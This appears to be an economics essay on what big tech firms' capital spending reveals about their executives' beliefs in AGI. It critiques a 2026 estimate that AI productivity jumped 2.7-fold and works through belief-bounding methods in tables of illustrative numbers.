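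Economists call a surprise that hits everyone at once an aggregate shock. *Unanticipated Aggregate Disturbances and Tests of the Life-Cycle Consumption Model* points out that rational forecasters' errors should be unrelated to past information over time, but not necessarily across families in the same period. In *Rationalizing Rational Expectations*, D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2020) show that researchers can still test whether people forecast rationally if, for example, a recession lowers everyone's income by the same proportion, because they can estimate that proportion and correct for it. But if a shock can affect people in sufficiently varied ways, almost any set of beliefs is compatible with rational forecasting, and they prove that no reasonable test can detect irrational beliefs.

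More years of data can solve the problem for shocks that recur. Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco (2015), in *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks*, recommend combining data on many households or firms with a long history of the shock. In their simulations, ignoring aggregate shocks made people look five to six times as risk-averse as they were. Recessions have happened often enough to provide such a history, but AGI has never arrived, and its first arrival can happen only once. The returns on chips bought in 2025, 2026 and 2027 mostly depend on that same arrival, so adding those years of capex doesn't add independent events.

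Researchers have still inferred beliefs about single events from investment. In *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2022) studied a US rule that limited mercury and other toxic emissions from coal power plants but might not have survived legal challenges. They estimated from the plants' decisions to invest or close that the perceived probability of enforcement fell as low as 43%.

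Their method doesn't need errors to average out, because it uses a model of what each decision would earn with and without enforcement. An earlier paper, *Measuring Policy Uncertainty Using Coal Power Plants' Investment and Exit Decisions* (Zhang 2020), combined such a model with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how the behavior of two groups changes over the same period. An equivalent study for AGI would need data centers that were alike except that AGI would affect the profits of only some of them. It would also need credible estimates of those profits, which are much harder to make than estimates of the cost of meeting an emissions rule.

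*Did US Politicians Expect the China Shock?* (Bombardini, Li and Trebbi, 2023) also used moment inequalities to study one large change, China's growth as an exporter. It analyzed repeated votes in the US House of Representatives on trade with China over about two decades. An earlier version found that politicians could have predicted the initial shock in the early 1990s, but not the one around 2000, when China entered new industries. The researchers could compare the votes with what later happened to the representatives' constituents, but nobody can yet compare capex with AGI's effects on the companies that invested.

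### When one firm spends more

A change in a firm's spending can show which way its belief moved, even if an outsider doesn't know the returns exactly. Suppose a risk-neutral firm turns down a data center one year and builds an identical one the next. If its returns, costs and constraints are the same in both years, its break-even probability *T* is also the same. The firm's *p* was at most *T* in the first year and at least *T* in the second, so *p* didn't fall, whatever the value of *T*.

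The size of the change is harder to infer. The bold firm in the earlier example built a $10 billion data center and turned down a second one, which put its *p* between 20% and 37.5%. If it builds the second one a year later but turns down a third that would break even at 50%, its *p* is now between 37.5% and 50%, so it has risen by between 0 and 30 percentage points. A large increase in capex can come from a tiny change in belief if many projects have similar break-even probabilities.

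Even the direction of a change in belief is unclear if something else changed too. Suppose a firm's *p* stays at 15% and its return with AGI stays at $3 per dollar. If its return without AGI rises from 50 to 80 cents because ordinary demand is growing, its break-even probability falls from 20% to 9%. The firm then builds a data center it had turned down, even though its view of AGI hasn't changed. Stronger ordinary demand could also explain why Amazon raised its planned capex in July.

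An analyst also has to rule out the other causes described earlier, such as late deliveries, higher component prices, easier borrowing, payments under old contracts, accounting changes and new beliefs about rivals. For example, Microsoft's capex could jump when delayed chips arrive, even if its executives had become less confident of AGI.

*p* can rise over time without any news. Suppose an executive puts the chance of AGI at 5% by the end of 2030 and 40% by the end of 2031. For equipment that lasts five years, *p* is 5% if it is bought at the end of 2025 and 40% if it is bought a year later. The executive's forecast is the same in both cases, but the later purchase will still be in use during 2031, the year in which they think AGI is most likely to arrive out of those covered by the forecast.

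Comparing firms can remove some of these alternative explanations. If chip prices affect Amazon and Microsoft equally, comparing their spending increases may remove that effect. But if both companies became more confident of AGI after seeing the same research result, the comparison removes that change too. It can then show at most that one company's belief rose more than the other's, and only if the analyst also knows how productive each firm's capital is.

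Comparing two kinds of spending within one firm helps rule out cheap credit as an explanation. Cheap credit would favor both kinds, so it probably isn't the only reason a company orders more AI chips while buying fewer conventional servers. The company might still have more customers for today's AI. A rise in capital spending would be better evidence of growing confidence in AGI if it came while AI sales were disappointing, chips were getting more expensive and lenders were demanding higher interest. All three would normally lead a firm to spend less, so fewer other explanations would remain, although the firm might still be spending out of fear of its rivals.

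## Testing a published estimate based on investment data

The closest published attempt to infer beliefs about AI from capex is a June 2026 paper by Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan, who works at the investment firm Point72. They conclude that the capex of the five biggest spenders makes sense only if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. The paper also gives probabilities for further jumps in productivity, but capex doesn't support those estimates. It supports only the 2.7 figure, and only if that jump has already happened.

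### How the model works

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's output is

*Y* = *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3),

where *z* is productivity and *K* is the stock of capital, mainly chips and buildings. Capital has diminishing returns. Doubling *K* alone raises output by only 26%, while doubling *K* and *z* together doubles it.

Firms add capital until they expect the last dollar's worth to earn 40 cents over the following year. Of that, 25 cents covers depreciation and 15 cents is the return investors require.

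Now and then *z* jumps, which Wachter and Wachter call a boom. They adapted the idea from models of rare disasters, in which a shock destroys capital and productivity in the same proportion, so firms have no reason to change how much they invest. A boom raises productivity but leaves the capital stock unchanged. Each chip then earns more than the required 40 cents per dollar, and firms buy more chips until the last one earns 40 cents again. In this model, that happens when *K* has grown by the same factor as *z*, so an outsider can infer the size of the jump from the growth in the capital stock.

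### From $2,452 billion to 2.7

The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this was just enough to replace what wore out that year. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the firms owned $155 billion / 0.25, or $620 billion, of capital.

Let *J* be the factor by which productivity then jumped. The firms now want 620*J* billion dollars of capital. In the first year they have 75% of the old stock left and buy the rest, which costs 620(*J* − 0.75). In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new, larger stock, which costs 620 × 0.25*J*. Over four years they spend

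620 × (1.75*J* − 0.75).

Capex for 2024 through 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including forecasts for the last two years. Setting the two equal gives

*J* = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69.

The formula doesn't include any forecast of AGI. It also doesn't include the required return, because that affects the old and new capital stocks in the same way.

A 2.69-fold jump would at first raise the sector's output by 93%, with the same equipment. Output would reach 2.69 times its old level only after the firms had added the extra capital. The jump also applies only to a sector that made up about 3% of the economy before the boom. On a June conference call, published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter said some people on X had misunderstood this. For the whole economy, the model implies about 5%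 of extra output by 2030, which she compared with the information technology boom of the 1990s.

Applying the same formula to each firm separately gives very different results:

| Company | 2022 capex ($ billions) | 2024–2027 capex ($ billions) | Implied jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 |
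| All five | 155 | 2,452 | 2.7 |

This doesn't mean Oracle's executives expect three times as much from AI as Amazon's do. Oracle had very little capital in 2022, so any serious entry into the data center business would have multiplied it. Amazon's 2022 capex included a lot of warehouses, which makes its later growth look smaller.

### How much the inputs matter

The companies had spent only $607 billion of the $2,452 billion, about a quarter, by the end of the paper's 2025 column. The largest part, $1,090 billion, is an estimate for 2027. Updating the 2026 figures to the companies' October guidance raises the jump only from 2.69 to 2.73. The total also omits about $70 billion that Microsoft and Oracle spent in the second half of 2025, because the paper switches from their fiscal years to roughly calendar years after the 2025 column. Adding this money would raise the jump to 2.75 at most.

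Other inputs matter much more. In the table below, the 15% depreciation case comes from Wachter and Wachter. The other recalculations are new and use illustrative inputs.

| Change to the calculation | Implied jump |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Equipment depreciates by 15% a year | 2.2 |
| Equipment depreciates by 40% a year | 3.1 |
| Capex in 2027 is the same as in 2026 | 2.4 |
| Required return falls from 15% to 10% during the boom | 2.2 |
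| Required return rises from 15% to 20% | 3.2 |
| $50 billion of each year's capex is not for AI | 3.5 |
| $100 billion of each year's capex is not for AI | 5.8 |
| Capital builds up year by year, as it did in reality | 3.5 |

Faster depreciation raises the estimate because it implies a smaller initial stock of equipment, so later capex expands it by a larger proportion. Replacement spending of $155 billion in 2022 implies a stock of $388 billion if 40% of equipment wears out each year, but $1,033 billion if 15% does.

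Wachter and Wachter report the 2.2 but don't adopt it. They argue that the jump is a real change in technology, which shouldn't depend on a convention about depreciation. But they used a depreciation rate of 25% to calculate the 2.7, so the objection applies equally to that figure.

The split between AI and other capex has the largest effect. Wachter and Wachter count all $155 billion of the 2022 spending as AI investment and acknowledge that the true jump is larger if some of that money went to other things. If $100 billion a year has always gone to warehouses, offices and ordinary servers, AI capex started at $55 billion and the jump more than doubles to 5.8.

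The estimate also depends on when the firms invest. In the formula, they reach their new capital stock at once by spending $1.2 trillion in 2024, but they actually spent $226 billion that year. Adding each year's actual or forecast capex and subtracting depreciation gives a stock of $2,162 billion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the original. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter put the jump at 3.4 to 5.0 if the firms catch up late in the period.

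The required return cancels out only if it stays the same. If investors became willing to accept 10% instead of 15%, firms would want more equipment even without a jump. Wachter and Wachter think the required return rose, if anything, which would make their estimate too low.

Errors can also add up. Depreciation of 15%, flat capex in 2027 and a required return that falls to 10% give a jump of only 1.5. Depreciation of 40%, a required return that rises to 20% and $100 billion a year of other capex give a jump of 8.0. Both combinations are extreme, but the formula can produce either number from the same published capex.

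### Where the 50% and the 4% come from

Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and again in 2030. AI adds about 5% to output if neither jump happens (25% probability), 20% if one does (50%), and 58% if both do (25%), a scenario they call the "singularity".

The 50% yearly chance was not based on capex. It starts in 2028, after the last capex in the formula, so replacing it with 10% or 90% would still give a jump of 2.69. But the forecast would change considerably. The average gain in output, weighted by the probabilities of the three scenarios, is 8.5% if the yearly chance is 10%, 26% if it is 50%, and 51% if it is 90%.

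They chose 50% because a yes-or-no outcome is most uncertain when both answers are equally likely. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that "nobody knows" what will happen and that a coin flip is the best way to model this. Her interviewer, Teddy Downey, asked why she didn't use a figure such as 30%, given how far AI products fell short of people's claims. She replied that few forecasters in 2007 had considered what happened in 2008, so there was value in admitting how little we know.

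But someone who doesn't know the probability can say only that it is between 0 and 100%, so ignorance doesn't justify choosing 50%. Assuming 50% also gives different results depending on the period it is applied to. A 50% chance of a jump in each of two years makes at least one jump 75% likely, whereas a 50% chance over the two years together implies about 29% a year. One could describe either assumption as maximum uncertainty.

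Wachter and Wachter support the choice by citing how much forecasts differ, including forecasts of AGI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI was about 2028 when they checked in March 2026, and the middle half of forecasts ran from late 2026 to 2031. Their 50% therefore relies partly on AGI forecasts, so it is not fully independent evidence for near-term AGI.

Wachter and Wachter derive the chance of a jump after 2030, about 4% a year, from stock prices. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 index traded at about 94 times their yearly dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a return of about 8% a year after inflation, which is the 2.7% return on safe government bonds plus 5% for the risk of owning stocks, rounded up. If dividends provide 1 percentage point of that return, growth must provide the other 7. A jump adds 169%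 to productivity, so a yearly chance of 0.07/1.69, or about 4%, produces average growth of 7% a year.

This calculation attributes all the expected growth in American dividends to AI. If 2 percentage points of that growth came from ordinary economic growth, the annual chance of a jump would be 3%. If investors required an extra return of only 3% for the risk of owning stocks, it would be 2.7%. If the typical jump were tenfold, an annual chance of 0.8% would produce the same 7% growth. Even a perfect calculation would measure the beliefs of shareholders, who don't decide how many data centers to build.

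### Catching up or investing ahead

Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the firms were playing "catch up" for a boom that had "essentially already occurred". But firms might also buy equipment because they expect a jump that hasn't happened yet. The paper's equations show how likely they would have to think that jump is.

Let *p* here be the probability that productivity will be *M* times as high next year. Firms can't add equipment the moment a jump happens, so for that year each dollar of capital earns *M*^(2/3) times as much as it would have otherwise. On average, the chance of a jump multiplies the earnings of capital by

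Ω(*p*) = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *M*^(2/3).

The capital stock that firms want is proportional to Ω(*p*)^(3/2). Suppose no jump has happened and firms saw no chance of one in 2022. Expectations alone must then explain why they want 2.69 times as much capital. Solving Ω(*p*)^(3/2) = 2.69 gives Ω(*p*) = 1.93, and therefore

*p* = 0.93 / (*M*^(2/3) − 1).

The table shows the results, which Wachter and Wachter don't calculate. The jump sizes are illustrative.

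| Size of the expected jump | Return on the last dollar if it happens (R_A) | Yearly probability that fits the capital stock | Highest yearly probability that could last forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.18 | 49% | 3.8% |
| 10-fold | 1.49 | 26% | 1.7% |
| 100-fold | 4.53 | 4.5% | 0.15% |
| 1,000-fold | 18.6 | 0.9% | 0.015% |

A 2.69-fold jump can explain the capital stock only if the firm is 100% certain it will happen, and no smaller jump can explain the stock.

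The probabilities in the third column can't be permanent. If average productivity growth stayed above the 15% required return forever, the firm's future profits would have an infinite present value, and the model would have no solution. A permanent *p* must therefore be below 0.15/(*M* − 1), the limit shown in the last column. A firm could put the chance of a tenfold jump at 26% for a year or two, but not every year from now on. Wachter and Wachter limit their own 50% probability to two years for the same reason.

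The bounds derived earlier follow from these numbers. In 2022, a dollar of equipment earned 40 cents a year. With 2.69 times as much equipment and no jump, diminishing returns cut that to 21 cents. Adding the 75 cents of equipment left at the end of the year and discounting at 15% gives an R_N of 0.83. For a tenfold jump, R_A is 1.49, and the break-even probability is 0.17/0.66, or 26%, as in the table.

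If the 2.69-fold jump has already happened, the last dollar still earns 40 cents a year, so R_N is 1 and there is no lower bound. If productivity has only doubled so far, belief in a 6% chance of a tenfold jump is enough to explain the remaining 1.34-fold increase in capital.

The choice between these explanations therefore depends on what the equipment earns today, which total capex doesn't measure. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI appears to have had little effect on aggregate productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. This is only weak evidence that a jump hasn't already happened, since even a large jump in such a small sector would take years to add 5% to national output. They also find that the companies producing AI models have grown extremely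 fast. The cloud profits described earlier suggest that Amazon and Alphabet, at least, may be catching up with existing demand.

Jessica Wachter's own remarks support both readings. Later in the same call, she said productivity at these firms should rise 2.7-fold by 2030 to justify their capex, which sounds more like a forecast than a description of something that has happened. In the May slides, Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that some of the spending probably reflects the chance of future booms, and that their method attributes that part to the size of the past boom.

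Applying this to AGI requires an estimate of how large a jump in output it would cause. Wachter and Wachter make a rough estimate by treating Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. That is 22 times what they expect the AI sector to produce after 2027, equivalent to about three more booms. If the first boom hasn't happened, the jump should be measured from the sector's earlier output of $870 billion, which makes it 60-fold. The formula then gives a yearly probability of about 6.5%.

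That figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the geniuses arrive all at once and that the firms that own the chips receive everything they produce. It also uses the instant adjustment that gave 2.69. With the year-by-year capital stock, which is 3.5 times the original, the figure rises to about 9%. The model also assumes that capital receives a third of the AI sector's income, but the true share may be higher because data centers need a lot of equipment and few staff. With a 60% share, the probability of a hundredfold jump that fits the capital stock would double from 4.5% to 9%.

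The probability also covers a single year, unlike the chance of AGI within an asset's working life. In the simple version of the model, a disappointed firm can get rid of its extra equipment a year later without a loss, so it only has to think one year ahead. A real firm would struggle to sell thousands of used chips when every other buyer had been disappointed too, so it would need to be more confident of a jump next year or see some chance of one in later years.

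### Bubbles, races and cautious managers

The formula gives the productivity jump that would justify the capex, but managers may have misjudged. Wachter and Wachter compare this possibility to the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers then needed. If AI is a similar bubble, the true productivity gain is smaller than 2.7-fold, and they write that the buildout will have been the largest misallocation of capital in history. A bubble is less of a problem for inferring what executives believe, because executives who overestimate AI still reveal their beliefs when they invest, as long as they are trying to make money.

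A listener on the June call asked whether there was good reason to think that companies invest rationally. Jessica Wachter agreed that the paper assumes they do, and defended the assumption by saying that the largest American companies had mostly invested well over the past 20 years. Downey disagreed, arguing that these companies had often grown by buying competitors and that Meta's spending on the metaverse had failed. Neither offered data on how often large investments pay off.

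Managers can also invest too little, because they dislike risk, stick to old habits or prefer a quiet life. A company with little competition may invest less to keep prices high. In each case, the same capex would imply a larger jump. Windfall Trust adds that the estimate may be too low if firms wanted more computing than they could get. It advises readers to treat the scenarios with further booms as tail cases. But the paper gives those scenarios a combined probability of 75%, so a reader who follows this advice has to reject the 50% assumption.

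The estimate doesn't seem to have changed since June. In September, Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) still reported that productivity might have to nearly triple. A Knowledge at Wharton podcast later that month, *The Productivity Bet Behind the AI Boom* (2026), covered the same question. Readers can try other inputs in Wachter's spreadsheet, the *AI transition calculator*.

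Winner-take-all races are a harder objection to dismiss. If each of five firms expects to win the whole market, each builds enough for all the customers, and together they build far more than the market needs. No single set of consistent beliefs would then justify the total. Wachter and Wachter reply that, in their firm-by-firm estimates, each firm's own capex still implies a jump of at least 2.0, even if the firm acts as though it will be the only survivor.

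That reply doesn't rule out a race. In the formula, a firm's "productivity" stands for anything that proportionally increases the capital it wants, and winning its rivals' customers would do that. Amazon accounted for $64 billion of the five firms' $155 billion of capex in 2022. If it expected to take over the whole market at its 2022 size, it would want 155/64, or 2.4, times as much capital even with no improvement in AI, which is more than the 2.0 in the table. The same calculation gives 5.0 for Meta and Alphabet, 6.5 for Microsoft and 31 for Oracle, all above their estimates. Executives at the five firms could therefore have approved all this capex without believing that AI had improved or ever would, if they each expected their own firm to drive out the other four.

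Probably nobody holds such an extreme belief, but a weaker version would still explain part of the spending. If Amazon expected to raise its market share from 41% to 60%, it would want 1.45 times as much capital, and its implied jump would fall from 2.0 to about 1.4.

Another listener asked whether the companies might be counting on a government bailout. Jessica Wachter said the model doesn't include one and that a bailout would be "ridiculous". Even so, executives may expect one. If they think the government would cover some of their losses, R_N is higher than the model assumes.

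## Narrowing the range and reporting it

In the example with invented returns, a firm's spending implies a *p* between 2.2% and 61.5%, a range too wide to settle most arguments about AGI. An analyst could narrow it by observing how the firm's choices change with prices, by assuming that its executives' beliefs stay close to some reference, or by finding evidence about the executives other than the firm's spending. All of these require more than published capex figures.

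### Watching choices change with prices

In the γ example, a firm put half its wealth into equipment that returned $4 per dollar with AGI and 20 cents without it. A moderately cautious firm with a *p* of 53% would do this, and so would a more cautious one with a *p* of 82%. But the two would respond differently to a change in price. Suppose the equipment becomes 25% more expensive, so that a dollar spent on it returns only $3.20 or 16 cents. Solving the first-order condition again gives the share of its wealth that each firm would now invest:

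| γ | *p* that explains investing half | Share invested after the price rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 26% |
| 1 | 53% | 41% |
| 2 | 82% | 48% |
| 3 | 95% | 51% |

An outsider who saw the share fall from 50% to 41% could conclude that γ is 1 and *p* is 53%, if γ is constant and the outsider knows the returns.

Kübler and Polemarchakis prove that an outsider may not need to know either. If investors' purchases at different prices and levels of wealth are visible, they can reveal the investors' attitudes to risk, their probabilities and even the payoffs they expect. The proof has several conditions:

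- The investor maximizes expected utility and values money the same way in every state, which rules out the state-dependent value of money discussed earlier.
- The investor's beliefs don't change while prices and wealth do.
- The outsider sees what the investor consumes today and how much of each asset the investor buys, at every combination of prices and wealth in some continuous range. The range can be small.
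- The utility function *u* is smooth enough that its shape over a small range determines its shape everywhere.
- No combination of states can imitate another state. If the investor has other income *e* in a state and a portfolio *y* pays *Ry* there, the functions *u*(*e* + *Ry*) for the different states, together with a constant, must be linearly independent.

The last condition fails in some common models. An investor with logarithmic utility and no future income, who can buy only one asset, a risky one, puts a fixed share of wealth into it. That share is β/(1 + β), where β is the weight on future consumption relative to today's. If β is 1, the share is one half, whether the investor thinks AGI is certain or impossible. Better prospects make saving more rewarding, but they also let the investor save less and still be well off later, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel exactly.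 If this investor can also buy a safe asset, the condition holds.

It doesn't always work for investors with constant absolute risk aversion, who don't take more risk as they get richer. If their future income is uncertain, their purchases may depend only on a state's probability multiplied by a term for their income in that state. An outsider then can't tell whether they think AGI is likely or expect to be poor if it arrives.

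Even when every condition holds, a finite number of purchases isn't enough to identify beliefs exactly. *Supplement to "The Identification of Beliefs from Asset Demand"* (Kübler and Polemarchakis, 2017) shows that the inferred beliefs approach the true ones only as the observations fill the whole range of prices and wealth.

Laboratories can come closer to this than markets can. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three securities 50 times, at widely varying prices, with each security paying out in a different state. Only 20 people's choices fitted any stable preferences perfectly, and nobody's fitted expected utility perfectly. For about 29% of participants, the departures from expected utility amounted to less than a tenth of the budget. So even with 50 choices per person, the theorem's first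 condition holds only approximately, and for some people not very well.

Companies make far fewer choices, although the price of their equipment did change in 2026. Amazon added roughly $20 billion to its 2026 spending plan in July and attributed the increase to the cost of memory chips (Chen, 2026, *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion*). If a firm keeps buying the same equipment at a higher price when it could have stopped, its lower bound on *p* rises. In the example with invented returns, if equipment becomes 10% more expensive but earns no more, the highest plausible returns on the last dollar fall from $10 to $9.09 with AGI and from $0.80 to $0.73 without it. This raises the lower bound on *p* from 2.2% to 3.3%.

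But the demand for AI computing that made memory expensive may also have raised what a data center can earn. A firm might therefore keep buying because it expects higher rents, without having a high *p*. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects memory to take 47% of the major cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, because of both higher prices and larger orders.

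Many purchases also follow from earlier commitments rather than new decisions at the new price. Shilov (2026) reported in August, in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, that big technology companies had already made commitments of nearly $2 trillion. Shortages also obscure how buyers respond to the new price. Tu (2026) reported, in *Google raises capex outlook as compute demand stays tight, boosting Foxconn*, that Alphabet said in July that AI computing remained in short supply. Its purchases may therefore partly reflect what suppliers could deliver.

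Borrowing costs matter more now that some firms need outside money. D'Innocenzio reported that Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September. But lenders may charge more because of bad news about AI, and the same news could change the executives' beliefs, which the theorem requires to stay fixed. A tax break for equipment would be better if legislators introduced it for reasons unrelated to AI. It would still provide only one or two new prices, and firms that expected it might postpone their orders. Such a change could tighten the bounds on *p*, but it would fall far short of meeting the theorem's conditions.

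### Limiting how far beliefs stray from a reference

An analyst who can't observe more choices might instead assume that executives' beliefs aren't too far from some reference belief. *Robust identification of investor beliefs* (Chen, Hansen and Hansen, 2020) develops a method of this kind for financial markets.

Stocks have historically returned much more than safe assets. Economists often assume that investors' expectations match the historical record, and conclude that investors must be very averse to risk. Chen, Hansen and Hansen instead assume moderate risk aversion (γ = 1, which they chose for convenience) and ask what investors would have to believe. They represent beliefs by a set of positive weights *N* that average 1 and make some outcomes more likely than in the historical record and others less likely. Investors are willing to hold an asset at its market price if

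E[*N* × *S* × *R*] = 1,

where *R* is the asset's return per dollar, *S* converts future money into today's value, and E is the average over the historical probabilities.

Many sets of weights satisfy this equation. The method keeps only those whose relative entropy, the average of *N* ln *N*, is below a chosen limit, and finds the highest and lowest forecasts among them. Relative entropy measures how easily data could distinguish two sets of probabilities, and it is zero if they are identical.

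The illustration uses quarterly US data from 1954 to 2016. It has 12 conditions, one for each of four returns (on Treasury bills and three standard stock factors) in each of three market states (stocks expensive, average or cheap relative to dividends). The historical probabilities don't satisfy these conditions, and the closest beliefs that satisfy them have a relative entropy of 0.0284 per quarter. At that value, the chance that a statistical test would wrongly reject the historical probabilities halves every 24.4 quarters (ln 2/0.0284).

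The closest beliefs are considerably more pessimistic than history. Historically, stocks were expensive 42% of the time and cheap 27%, while under the closest beliefs they are expensive 76% of the time and cheap only 4%. This is pessimistic because returns tended to be lower after stocks were expensive. To get a range of beliefs, Chen and colleagues set the limit 20% above the minimum, which shortens the halving time to about 20 quarters. They call this choice "a bit arbitrary" and say it is a judgment call whether the resulting beliefs are plausible.

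For AGI there are only two outcomes, so the calculation is simpler. If the reference probability is *q* and the limit is κ, then *p* must satisfy

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) ≤ κ.

For example, if the reference is 20% and the limit is 0.05, the left side at a *p* of 33.5% is 0.173 − 0.123, or 0.05. It is also 0.05 at about 8.5%, so *p* lies between about 8.5% and 33.5%.

That range is less than half as wide as the one from 2.2% to 61.5%, but both its ends come from the reference and the limit, not from the spending. In the stock market illustration, the data contradicted the reference, so beliefs had to be at least 0.0284 away from it. Here the reference of 20% already fits the spending, so the minimum distance is zero. The rule that Chen and colleagues used can't supply a limit in this case, because it increases the minimum distance by 20%, which still gives zero.

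An analyst who publishes the narrower range would have to justify both numbers. The analyst can't take the reference probability from past frequencies, because AGI has never arrived and its frequency is therefore zero. The method keeps any event with a reference probability of zero at zero, so it would imply that every executive thinks AGI is impossible. The analyst could instead use a survey of AI researchers if it asked about the same event and period, but would need a reason to think that executives, who see unreleased models and have money at stake, hold similar beliefs.

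The limit is even harder to defend. For a recurring event, a relative entropy of 0.05 means that the chance of wrongly rejecting the reference halves about every 14 observations, but the first arrival of AGI can happen only once. An analyst might look at how far executives' private forecasts of earlier technologies differed from those of outside experts, if companies released such records.

A limit of 0.05 around 20% is also quite restrictive. It excludes anyone who puts *p* at 50%, and Amodei's even odds on a "country of geniuses" within one to three years imply a *p* at least that high. Including a *p* of 50% would require a limit of 0.223, which would also allow a *p* of zero. Chen, Hansen and Hansen (2024), in *Robust inference for moment condition models without rational expectations*, describe the limit as a way to "bound irrationality", but an executive whose belief about AGI is far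 from the reference might be better informed than whoever chose the reference.

### Finding out what executives believe and want

The investment game that Bellemare and colleagues ran shows how evidence from outside a choice can help. In their model, senders cared about the money they expected to get back and also got a bonus from investing itself, for instance out of generosity. They used the senders' stated expectations to estimate a weight of 0.117 on each dollar expected back and a bonus of 0.569, in units that have no meaning outside the model.

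At that weight, the bonus is between −1.07 and 1.74 if senders could hold any beliefs. The earlier assumption that senders didn't expect to get back less by investing narrows the range to between −1.07 and 1.04. The estimate lies inside both ranges. The wider range allows for every possible answer, so the estimate had to lie inside it, but it could have fallen outside the narrower one if the senders' stated beliefs had contradicted the assumption. This gives some support to both the assumption and the stated beliefs.

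The experimenters didn't pay senders for accurate answers, so senders might have adjusted their stated beliefs to justify what they had done. To check, the experimenters had about a third of the participants act as observers, who answered the same questions without making any decisions. The observers' beliefs didn't differ significantly from the senders'.

This study used stated beliefs to learn about preferences, whereas an analyst of capex wants to learn about beliefs. The simplest approach is to ask executives for their *p*, but they may have reasons to impress people that the students in the laboratory did not have, such as raising money, recruiting researchers or influencing regulators. Confidential surveys would be better than interviews, and forecasts a company wrote for its own board when approving a data center would be better still.

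Chen and colleagues suggest using survey forecasts either as extra conditions on beliefs or as a separate check on the bounds. Using an executive's stated *p* as a condition replaces the range with that number, so the spending again adds nothing. Keeping it separate tests whether it is consistent with the firm's spending. An answer of 1% would fall outside the range of 2.2% to 61.5%, so either the answer or one of the assumptions would be wrong. An answer of 40% would fit, but that is weak confirmation because the range spans 59 percentage points.

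An analyst could also make up for the lack of real price changes by asking executives how likely they would be to buy the same chips at twice the price. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) shows that such answers can help even if people misjudge what they would do, as long as the same hidden traits drive their answers and their real choices. The method works best when the answers and choices come from the same people, and it generally gives only bounds when they come from separate groups. It also relies on averages over many people, which is a limitation here because very few people approve data centers.

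Evidence about preferences mainly helps with the upper bound, since the lower bound already holds for any degree of caution if AGI would make the owner richer. In the example, the next dollar would return at least $1.50 with AGI and 20 cents without it. If the firm counts each dollar lost as *k* dollars, its refusal to spend that dollar implies

*p* ≤ 0.8*k* / (0.8*k* + 0.5).

The upper bound is 83% if *k* is at most 3, 71% if *k* is at most 1.5, and 61.5% if the firm is risk-neutral. An analyst could estimate *k* from the firm's decisions about projects with better-known odds, such as ordinary warehouses, but the firm might be more careful with a bet large enough to ruin it.

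### Reporting the result

A useful report first specifies the decision-maker, the exact event, the date of the decision and the life of the asset. It then takes the full range of 0–100% and adds one group of assumptions at a time, so readers can stop at the last row they accept. This table applies this method to the running example. The returns, the reference and the limit are illustrative.

| Assumptions added | Range for *p* | Evidence that could support them |
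|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | None needed |
| The last dollar returns at most $10 with AGI and 80 cents without it. The owner doesn't seek risk, use data centers to hedge against AGI or value money more after AGI. | 2.2–100% | Profits on recent equipment, and who bears the losses |
| The firm could have spent the next dollar, which would have returned at least $1.50 with AGI and 20 cents without it. It counts a lost dollar as at most three and values money no less after AGI. | 2.2–83% | Rejected projects, loan offers and suppliers' delivery dates |
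| The firm is risk-neutral. | 2.2–61.5% | Decisions about projects with known odds |
| Beliefs are within a relative entropy of 0.05 of a 20% reference. | 8.5–33.5% | Private forecasts compared with the reference |

The order of the rows affects how much each assumption seems to narrow the range. If the reference and its limit came first, the range would start at 8.5–33.5% and the spending assumptions would not narrow it at all. An analyst should therefore also report the range without the last row, since only that range comes from investment.

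Assuming that the next dollar would have earned the same as the last one also narrows the range, from 2.2–61.5% to 7.4–33.3%, as shown earlier. The last row of the table gives almost the same range, but only because of the numbers chosen for the examples. The first range depends on how finely a firm can adjust its spending and the second on a forecast from outside the firm, so their similarity doesn't support either.

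Sensitivity checks show which inputs matter. If the last dollar might return $1 without AGI, as it might for Amazon or Alphabet, the lower bound in the middle three rows falls to zero, while the last row doesn't change. The last row does depend heavily on the reference and the limit. The next table combines several choices of each with the range from 2.2% to 61.5%:

| Reference | Limit of 0.01 | Limit of 0.05 | Limit of 0.10 |
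|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0–14.5% | 2.2–20.7% | 2.2–25.7% |
| 20% | 14.6–25.8% | 8.5–33.5% | 4.6–39.5% |
| 50% | 42.9–57.1% | 34.3–61.5% | 28.0–61.5% |
| 80% | empty | empty | 60.5–61.5% |

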